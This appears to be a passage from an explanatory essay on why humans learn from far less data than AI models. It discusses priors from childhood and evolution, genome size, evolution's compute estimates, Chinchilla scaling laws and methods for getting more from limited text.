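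The tester also had advantages. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know when they start a new game. They built a simple platform game and made versions in which plain blocks replaced recognisable objects, textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on, similar things no longer looked alike, or gravity pulled sideways. Each change slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main visual cues to objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

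A program that learned through curiosity, playing a smaller version of the game, was hardly affected by most of the changes because it started without knowledge such as that ladders are for climbing. But it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike. Even in the hardest version, people knew that objects persist and that pressing a key makes something happen. The experiment therefore removed only part of their advantage and can't show how a person with no prior knowledge would learn.

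### Which kind of learning to compare

Dubey's result suggests that a person's first two hours with a game are more like fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, than like training from random weights. Comparisons with models trained from scratch produce the most extreme ratios of model experience to human experience. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II from about 18 years of recorded human games and then played itself for roughly 13,300 years of game time, while a person can become a competitive player in less than a year.

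Driving is the usual example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. By 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, about 330,000 times as far. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles using its driver-assistance system.

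The teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to read signs. Patel argues that even if all of this counts, the companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, driving Tesla's distance would take 3,700 times as long, which is within Patel's range, but driving Waymo's would take only about 75 times as long.

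None of these ratios is reliable. The companies train on selected recordings, not on every mile, and Waymo adds billions of simulated miles. They also want their cars to drive better than new drivers, who are among the most dangerous on the road. The model has to fit on a computer in the car, and a larger model might need less driving data. Tesla's widely used Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

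Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, accepts that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire driving data is unfair. But he argues that nobody knows a general method that would let a system spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours with little instruction. If anyone did, Byrnes argues, they would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

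That argument is stronger than the ratio of miles because it allows the machine as much earlier experience as the teenager. But it relies on nobody having succeeded yet. A scaled-up relative of EfficientZero V2 might come close with a couple of years of varied driving, though the attempt would be expensive and the resulting model might be too large for a car. Byrnes doubts that size or cost is the real obstacle. Until someone makes a serious attempt, the lack of success could be due to missing algorithms or too little investment.

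### What a new skill costs

Patel also replies that if pretraining gives a model its equivalent of a childhood, the model should then need little training to learn new skills, as an educated adult does. Instead, AI companies pay large numbers of specialists to demonstrate tasks, explain their reasoning and write marking schemes. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and found job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

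Companies spend billions of dollars a year on demonstrations for training models, but they may buy more than a model needs. They want one model that is reliable across a whole profession, and they can spread the cost over millions of users, so they have little reason to find the smallest amount of data that would work. Patel doesn't compare a person and a model that reach the same level in the same skill. Still, if a few demonstrations were enough, it is hard to see why companies would spend so much on more.

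Models look most like people when they learn within a prompt. A large model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a programming tool after reading its manual once, without any change to its weights. But acquiring this ability takes a lot of data. Charpentier and colleagues found that it didn't develop reliably in models trained on 100 million words. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as those models were trained on. Unlike a teenager who has learned to drive, a model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone stores the text or trains the model on it.

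*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found a trade-off between prompting and fine-tuning when models learn from an expert's written comments on tasks without clear right answers. Putting the comments in a prompt reduced the amount of expert feedback needed by a factor of up to 50, but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of up to 20 and achieved all or nearly all of the improvement. The study covered only two tasks, and the expert was another language model.

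Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can fail. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model had to propose experiments that would improve other models. Putting 300 records of past experiments in its prompt raised its average score on one group of tasks from −7.94 to 4.04, while fine-tuning on past proposals brought no consistent gain. The paper's own method reached 17.06 with 200 real experiments by using a separate model to predict the results of more than 14,000 other proposals. As with EfficientZero V2, simulated practice made up for a shortage of real data.

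*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a fair test of new learning. Its AI agents and a human volunteer watched the same instructional videos and answered the same questions. Both improved with more videos, but the agents remained less accurate than the volunteer, who often needed only one good video. One volunteer is far too few to measure the gap, and the paper presents the human result only as a rough reference. Repeating the test with fifty volunteers who were new to the subject would cost little compared with a single training run.

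## What evolution supplies before learning starts

A newborn's brain already has structure, and many people think this explains why humans need so little data. They argue that this structure makes learning faster, and that evolution produced it by testing enormous numbers of animals, which is itself a kind of training. A language model starts from random weights, so in their view its training has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. If they are right, a fair comparison should add evolution's data and computation to the human side.

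There is good evidence that animals inherit useful brain structure. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but must learn to recognise individuals. Training a neural network combines the work of evolution and learning, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

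It is less clear that a model's training mostly repeats evolution's work. The training text contains many facts that nobody inherits, such as the date of a battle or the French word for cheese. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for evolution to prepare them for much of what they read. Evolution could still have given people a better way of learning from the same text than a model has, if the instructions for it fit in a genome.

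### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits:

3.2 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6.4 × 10^9 bits = 800 megabytes

Patel gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which is its size as a text file with one byte per letter. Four letters fit in one byte, so the correct figure is about 750 megabytes. Everyone has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

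Only part of the genome concerns the brain. Patel notes that 1 to 2% of the genome, or 8 to 16 megabytes, codes for proteins. The instructions for the brain could take up more than that, because other DNA controls when and where cells use each gene.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list its whole wiring diagram. A table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons needs about 90,000 bits, and the genome holds 200 million. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's wiring. Zador calculates that identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 580,000 human genomes. Listing only the synapses' strengths, at 4.7 bits each, would take 73,000 genomes. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Whatever evolution passes on about the brain's wiring must be highly compressed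 in the genome.

The genome's 800 megabytes are too few to list every synapse in the brain, but they are more than three times Landauer's estimate of everything a person remembers after thirty years, and about 500 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of what an English speaker knows about the language. A genome could also store a neural network with 400 million parameters at 16 bits each, about a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3 405B has.

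### What a short code can specify

A wiring rule can be much shorter than a list of the connections it produces. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Neurons can use molecules on one another's surfaces to find their targets, and much of the cortex seems to repeat similar circuits. A short rule for learning can produce even more. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game.

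Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much a small set of wiring rules could do. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label representing the molecules on a cell's surface. A much smaller network, the "genome", calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. The team trained the large network briefly, trained the genome to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the genome, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

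The large network had 636,010 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. When rebuilt from a genome with 1,973 parameters, it got 94% of digits right without further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome of 613 parameters, it still got 79% right.

The inheritance sometimes also helped with a new task. After the team trained a genome on photographs of subjects such as cars and cats, the network built from it learned to read house numbers in one pass through the training images instead of about 20. Copying every weight from the original network worked no better, though it transferred 92 times as many parameters. But a genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning to recognize types of clothing. On the original photographs, networks built from the genome started with higher scores, then improved at the same rate as ordinary networks that had reached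 those scores by training.

The experiment is only a loose model of evolution. The team copied what each generation had learned back into the genome, which animals can't do. The greatest compression the team achieved successfully was about 3,500-fold, for a network that played a video game, while fitting a list of the brain's connections into one genome would take about 580,000-fold compression. Larger networks might compress much further, because the smallest possible genome in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

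Adam Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that the brain's advantage lies mainly in the reward functions evolution gave it, not in its architecture. A reward function scores what happens to a learner, as hunger, pain and curiosity do, and the brain learns to get better scores. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, similarly thinks that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure the errors that learning should reduce. In his view, experience then sets the connections.

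A small amount of genetic information can specify a drive, because a drive only has to mark certain events as good or bad. Humans recognise face-like objects even in the womb, according to *Complex computation from developmental priors*. If a baby finds such patterns rewarding, she will look at real faces and so collect the data she needs to tell people apart.

Video games show how much a simple drive such as curiosity can help learning. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so a program that learns only from points gets almost no feedback. DeepMind's Agent57 also got rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari collection. Curiosity made the hard games learnable, but the program still needed far more play than a person does.

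Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap between people and language models. He attributes most of it to an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. The size of the genome can't settle this disagreement, because a learning algorithm might take only a few pages of code and so fit in the genome as easily as a set of drives.

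### How much data a compact prior saves

A prior can take very little information to specify and still greatly reduce the data needed for learning. For example, one line of code makes a convolutional network share its filters across an image, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately at every point.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to give language models a useful prior without using language. Their data came from 12 × 12 grids in which every cell had one of ten values. At each step, a small network with random weights used the values of a cell and its neighbours to set the cell's next value. Each sequence of grids used a different random network, so a model could predict what came next only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. The team left out sequences that a standard compression program could shrink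 too much, because these were too regular.

The models first trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Their perplexity was about 4 to 6% lower than that of models that skipped the grids. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They also reached the other models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. The grids even worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

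Part of that benefit came from a weak comparison. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from the grids. They then rescaled the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training, which improved the model that had never seen the grids by 9.0% and eliminated the difference between the two models.

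In another experiment, Stern and colleagues trained models on much less text. The grids still helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens, even when the researchers chose the best starting weights for each model, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. With 100 million tokens, extra passes through the same text were a better use of computation than the grids.

That is a good reason for a company not to use the grids, but a child can't repeat her childhood ten times. She has a fixed amount of language to learn from, and in this experiment a prior helped at roughly the amount a child hears. But even the 1.6-fold gain that Lee and colleagues reported is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold difference between the number of words a person learns from and the number a large model learns from.

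A prior also has to last through later learning. Stern and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting the grids as soon as training on text began. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, found something similar in a network they had prepared for learning languages. They trained it on thousands of artificial languages, adjusting its starting weights until it could learn a new one from a few examples. It also learned some aspects of English grammar better than a standard network did.

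In their *Comment* on that paper, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) trained the same network for longer and found that it got worse at handling new strings. They also taught it a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, it could match up to 38 As but failed with every longer string. The rule-based learner it was supposed to imitate had learned the rule for strings of any length.

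In both experiments, the prior was only a set of starting weights, which later training could overwrite. A drive such as hunger, or a rule for changing synapses, keeps acting throughout life. Drives and learning rules may therefore be more valuable to inherit than good starting weights, though neither experiment tested inherited drives or rules.

### The computation of evolution

The best-known estimate of evolution's total computation is by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI means transformative AI, with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. It is one of several biological quantities that Cotra used to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system:

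10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals alive at any one time, Cotra used the present population of nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10^20 and 10^22, because most animals with neurons have probably always been very small. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, which suggests around 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but there have been that many people for only a tiny fraction of the time since neurons appeared.

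Cotra had spent less time on this estimate than on the others and expected that more research could easily improve it. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews the main criticisms, including that the estimate counts computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested simulating an environment too, either one like the video game *Minecraft* or one as detailed as a scientific model of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these for the whole of evolution would take roughly 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, respectively. Either would add a negligible amount to the estimate's 10^41 FLOP, although the *Minecraft* figure is for a one-player world, which is hardly enough for 10^21 animals. The blogger Meandering Moose instead proposed simulating every atom in 10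 billion people and their surroundings, which would take 10^60 FLOP, but nobody has shown that evolution needs that much detail.

The estimate could also be too low because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. People can only live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it almost never does, so repeating the process might take many more attempts than Earth's history suggests. Ege Erdil estimated that this could multiply the computation by up to a million. But Erdil also argued that no correction for luck may be needed if the important abilities all evolved within the last 10 million years.

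Erdil also made an estimate based on energy. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and Landauer's formula gives the maximum number of bits that this energy could erase. Erdil then reduced the total because each FLOP would take many erasures, physical systems are far less efficient than the limit, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. The resulting estimate was 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

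Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, measured in FLOP per joule. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth as a whole does, so the result should be an upper bound.

| Estimate | What it is based on | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses | Energy, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^37 to 9 × 10^37 |
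| Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds | The same | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Activity of all nervous systems | 10^41 |
| Cotra, with Erdil's allowance for luck | The same, repeated up to a million times | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Erdil | Energy, with reductions from the Landauer limit | 10^45 |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom in people and their surroundings | 10^60 |

Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds are much lower than their reasoning alone supports. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would be enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A bound of 6 × 10^40 requires that only about one joule in 3 million went into computation. That may be realistic, since plants capture less than 1% of sunlight and animals eat only part of what plants produce. But the bound then depends on a fraction about as hard to estimate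 as the number of worms.

### Finding a learner and using one

These totals are estimates of what blind selection took to find a good learner. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer process, driven by survival and reproduction, that trains a fast inner one. The outer process wastes most of its data, because everything an animal sees and does affects the next generation's genes only through how many offspring the animal has. If 10^41 FLOP produced the 6.4 × 10^9 bits of the human genome, each bit took 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP, about 16,000 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra.

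A child doesn't repeat evolution's search, so her learning takes far less computation. She starts with less than a gigabyte of inherited instructions, and her brain does about 10^24 FLOP by age 32, assuming the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Adding evolution's computation to hers would be like adding decades of research on neural networks to the training compute of every new model. The same applies to data. However many animals lived and died to produce her genome, it holds about 1/25,000 as many bits as 40 trillion tokens of compressed text.

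If engineers knew how the brain learns, the computation needed to train a machine the same way would depend on how much a brain uses in a lifetime, not on evolution's total. Evolution's total is more useful for guessing how hard it will be to discover such a method. Even then, researchers can guide their search by calculating how changing each weight would affect an error, testing directly for fast learning, and borrowing ideas from the brain.

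Today's models took less than a trillionth of the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra estimates for evolution, even counting the experiments used to develop them. Many useful abilities therefore clearly don't require a search on evolution's scale. But none of these models can learn as much as a person from as little data, and finding a method that can might still take a great deal of computation.

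## Whether the brain's size explains how little data it needs

Perhaps people need little data because their brains are so big. Larger language models learn more from each token than smaller ones, and the brain has 10 to 100 times as many connections as the largest models of 2026. If a synapse does roughly the job of one parameter, a brain-sized model might learn from as little data as a person does, without a new learning rule.

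The brain looks oversized by the standards of AI companies. A common rule for getting the lowest error from a fixed amount of training compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. A person takes in about 2 × 10^8 tokens of language by the age of 18, or one for every 500,000 synapses. Evolution may have favored such a learner because an animal's lifespan limits how much data it can collect, but it can grow more synapses if it can supply them with energy. AI companies have been in the opposite position, because text has been plentiful and cheap while extra parameters have been expensive.

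At Koch and colleagues' rate for the optic nerve, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain the equivalent of 6 × 10^14 tokens. That is six per synapse, not far from the usual 20 tokens per parameter for training large language models. The argument from size therefore assumes that most of this input is repetitive and teaches the child very little, since otherwise the brain isn't unusually large for the data it receives.

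### The Chinchilla law

How far can extra parameters replace data? The standard answer comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. The constants A and B scale these two errors, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly each shrinks as N or D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69,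 A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate. To test this, a model called Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, and the scaling formula became known as the Chinchilla law.

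Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper and found that the formula with its published values fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the fit worse. Their own fit gives α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658, E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2,085. For a model like Chinchilla, the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new one implies about 20, which matches how Hoffmann's team trained it.

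*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. A brain would be the opposite case, with too many parameters for its data.

### How much data an unlimited model saves

The law makes it possible to calculate the most data that size could ever save. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a 1% increase in parameters means a 1% cut in tokens. The change lowers the size error by α% and raises the data error by β%. At the best balance, these two effects cancel:

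α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. It means that in a compute-optimal model the size error is β/α times the data error, so the two together come to:

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now suppose that the number of parameters becomes infinite. The size error disappears, so the data error can grow to fill the whole of that total without making the model any worse. If D′ is the number of tokens the infinite model needs, then:

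B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The original exponents give a saving of 8.5-fold and the corrected ones 7.1-fold. A and B have dropped out, so the saving is the same for small and large training runs. Most of it comes early, as these figures from the corrected fit show:

| Parameters, compared with a compute-optimal model | Data saved | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.5-fold | 2.9 times as much |
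| 100 times as many | 5.3-fold | 19 times as much |
| Unlimited | 7.1-fold | Unlimited |

Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and rounds the maximum saving to a factor of about 10. He puts the human advantage at a factor of thousands to millions, so he concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

Increasing a model's size can save more data if the model is smaller than the compute-optimal size. Llama 3 405B was trained on 37 tokens per parameter, and by the corrected fit an infinitely large model could match it with an eleventh of its data. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/170 of its data. Size may therefore explain much of the data that companies need for a small model, such as one that has to fit in a car's computer. But an eleventh of Llama 3 405B's text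 is 1.4 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times what a person takes in.

The law predicts that size would help even less with a person's own 200 million tokens, because nearly all of the avoidable error would come from the lack of data. A model with 10^12 parameters would need only about 4% more text than one with 10^14 to do equally well. If the law holds at this extreme, today's largest models are already big enough to get almost all the benefit of a brain's size.

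### Whether the law holds at the brain's proportions

Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law may not hold for a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses and as little data as a person gets. The smallest training set in their experiments was 25 times larger than a person's 200 million tokens of language, and 10^14 parameters, one per synapse, is about 6,000 times more than their largest model had. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the law on runs that used more compute than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula couldn't describe them. Those runs all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whereas a brain has 0.000002 tokens of language per synapse. Some of the five had losses up to 70% higher than other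 runs with similar compute, for reasons that remain unclear.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, traced part of the problem to the formula itself. The Chinchilla law adds the two errors together, so the benefit of extra parameters never depends on the amount of data. In the hundreds of training runs they analysed, increasing both together helped more than the law allows, and its errors were largest where parameters and data were most out of balance. Their version raises the sum of the two errors to a power, k:

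L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On the largest runs they held out from their own data, the new formula reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. But it doesn't strengthen the argument from size. Two models have the same loss when the sums inside the brackets are equal, so k doesn't affect how much data an infinitely large model saves. Their fitted exponents give a 7.7-fold saving on one set of training runs and only a 2.7-fold saving on another.

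### Gwern's proposal

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that all these laws describe one way of training. The Chinchilla experiments used transformers of a certain design, mostly standard settings and ordinary web text, and were not designed to learn as much as possible from each token. On this view, the 7-fold or 8-fold saving is a loose lower limit on what other methods might achieve.

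The history of scaling laws supports him. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer, partly because they changed the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, while Hoffmann's matched it to the length of the run.

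In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern thinks ordinary models quickly reach a low error by memorising facts and learning shortcuts, and then get stuck. People forget almost everything they read but are better at finding the general rule. To make a network learn like a person, he would use a dense one, in which every parameter is active for every token, with more than 10 trillion parameters and possibly more than 100 trillion. He would train it on only about 100 million words, chosen for variety and stripped of repetition.

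The learning rate would swing repeatedly between very high and low values. High rates would throw the network out of any solution based on memorising, which is the "catapulting" of the title. Low rates would let it settle into a better one. Strong weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights towards zero, would also make memorising harder. Gwern expects such a network to look like a failure for most of its training and then improve suddenly at many tasks.

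The idea comes partly from an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on a simple arithmetic task, it soon memorises the examples but gets new problems wrong. With much longer training, it sometimes switches to a method that solves the new problems too, and weight decay makes the switch more likely. The proposed size comes from theoretical work suggesting that image classifiers may need to be at least 100 times larger to avoid being fooled by tiny changes to a picture. Gwern guesses that models like GPT-4 have about a trillion parameters, and multiplying that by 100 gives 100 trillion.

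A good enough learner could in principle learn a language from as much data as a person gets. At 4 bits per token, a person's 200 million tokens contain 8 × 10^8 bits, over 60 times as many as Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an English speaker has to know about the language.

There are several reasons to doubt that a very large network would learn language from little data by grokking, which means memorising the examples first and finding a general solution later. Grokking experiments use tasks in which one short rule explains every example, while much of language, such as which sound means "cheese", follows no rule. Some researchers also think that, with well-chosen weight decay, networks can learn a general solution smoothly, without memorising first or being enormously oversized. Byrnes accepts that the idea of the brain as a gigantic language model is coherent, but he rejects it because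 brains keep learning throughout life, plan using a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers.

Gwern himself lists evidence that doesn't fit well with an explanation based on size. Brain volume varies a good deal between people but has a surprisingly small effect on intelligence. Children can also recover remarkably well after surgeons remove half of their brain early in life. This would make sense if the brain had far more synapses than it needs, but then the extra half can't be what lets people learn from so little data.

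The proposal is also hard to refute. Gwern acknowledges that there is essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on using such learning-rate swings in large ones. If someone tried it and got poor results, he could say that they had stopped too soon. He does suggest smaller tests, such as training models of several sizes with and without catapulting, then checking whether errors on the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems fall faster with size in the catapulted models. Researchers could run similar tests on small image classifiers with a single graphics chip.

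### Getting more from the same text

Other researchers have tried less unusual ways to learn more from a fixed amount of text. Companies have more reason to want these methods each year, because the compute used to train language models grows about fourfold annually while the supply of web text grows only 3%.

The simplest way to reduce the amount of data needed is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes through the same data work almost as well as training on an equal amount of new data. After about 40 passes, more repetition helps little. Each pass takes as much computation as the first, so four passes reduce the data needed almost fourfold but take four times the computation of a single pass.

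In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, about as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes through the data eventually made the models worse at predicting new text, because they had fitted the quirks of the training text. For example, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then tuned the settings for each model size and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, bigger models always did better.

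They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model seems to learn different patterns, and the averaged predictions of three models with 300 million parameters each were better than the team's estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The table shows how much data each method saves compared with ordinary training, for which the team had already chosen the best model size and number of passes. The compute figures are calculated from the training rule.

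| Method, with 200 million tokens | Data saved | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay, 8 passes | 2.1-fold | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| One model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 2.3-fold | Unlimited |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters, about 16 passes each | 3.75-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.2-fold | Unlimited |

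One pass over the data with a 300-million-parameter model, the team's default size, would take 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. The ensemble of five models took about 370 times as much, although the ordinary training it outperformed also made several passes.

These experiments are the closest thing so far to a test of whether size explains human learning, and the result is discouraging. On the team's curve, going from 1.4 billion parameters to a brain's 10^14 would raise the saving only from 2.1-fold to at most 2.3-fold. That is a very long extrapolation, because the experiments used 140 times the compute-optimal ratio of parameters to tokens and a brain's ratio is another 70,000 times higher. Kim's team also didn't try Gwern's learning-rate swings.

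They found further support for this when they repeated the comparison on more text, up to 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve to each method's results. The exponents for how error falls with more data were all between 0.23 and 0.24. The better methods therefore seem to reduce the data needed by the same factor at every scale, whereas Gwern hopes for a change in the exponent, which would make that factor grow with the amount of data.

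A small network can also keep much of the benefit of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate new text, then trained one model of the same size on a mixture of this and the original text. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. So a network may need more space to learn than to store what it has learned.

The team's most impressive figure is a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed for training on mathematical text. They further trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion tokens. But that comparison model used another team's original settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes through the data alone had raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, so better settings for the comparison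 model would probably have made the reduction smaller.

A third approach is to have the model generate extra training text from the text it was trained on. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched their training text for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method. They trained a model to generate the second document of each pair when given the first. Then they used it to produce many new documents from the original ones and trained a fresh model on the original and new documents.

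The fresh model had 3 billion parameters. In the larger experiment, it trained on a trillion tokens, though only 50 billion tokens of real text were available. It did better than a model that read the real text 20 times, and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in answering questions that came from having 20 times as much real text. Because a model improves more slowly as it gets more text, this doesn't amount to a 12-fold saving in data.

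The comparison held the number of training tokens constant, so it did not count the computation used to create the new documents. Generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on one. The model that wrote the documents also had to be trained on the real text first, and the search for related documents used a model from outside the experiment, trained on other data.

These savings partly overlap, because larger models and repeated passes each contribute to more than one of them. Even if they didn't overlap, multiplying the fourfold saving from repetition, the 7.1-fold saving from unlimited size and the 5.2-fold saving from unlimited ensembles would give a total of about 150-fold. Llama 3 405B would then need 100 billion tokens, still 500 times as many as a person. Some of that text goes into learning facts that no single person knows, so matching one person would take less,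 but nobody knows how much less.

### What a brain-sized network would cost

Training a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would cost surprisingly little if it used only as much data as a person receives. The figures in the table are for a dense network with 10^14 parameters, which matches the lowest synapse count. They are based on 100,000 chips that together do 10^20 FLOP/s, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and a rent of $3 per chip per hour.

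| Training data | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time | Rent | Compared with real training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's language by age 18, one pass | 2 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 20 minutes | $100,000 | 40% of GPT-3 |
| A person's sensory data, at 10^11 tokens, one pass | 10^11 | 6 × 10^25 | A week | $50 million | 3 times GPT-4, or 6% of GPT-6 Astra |
| Compute-optimal, at 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 380 years | $1 trillion | 1,200 times GPT-6 Astra |

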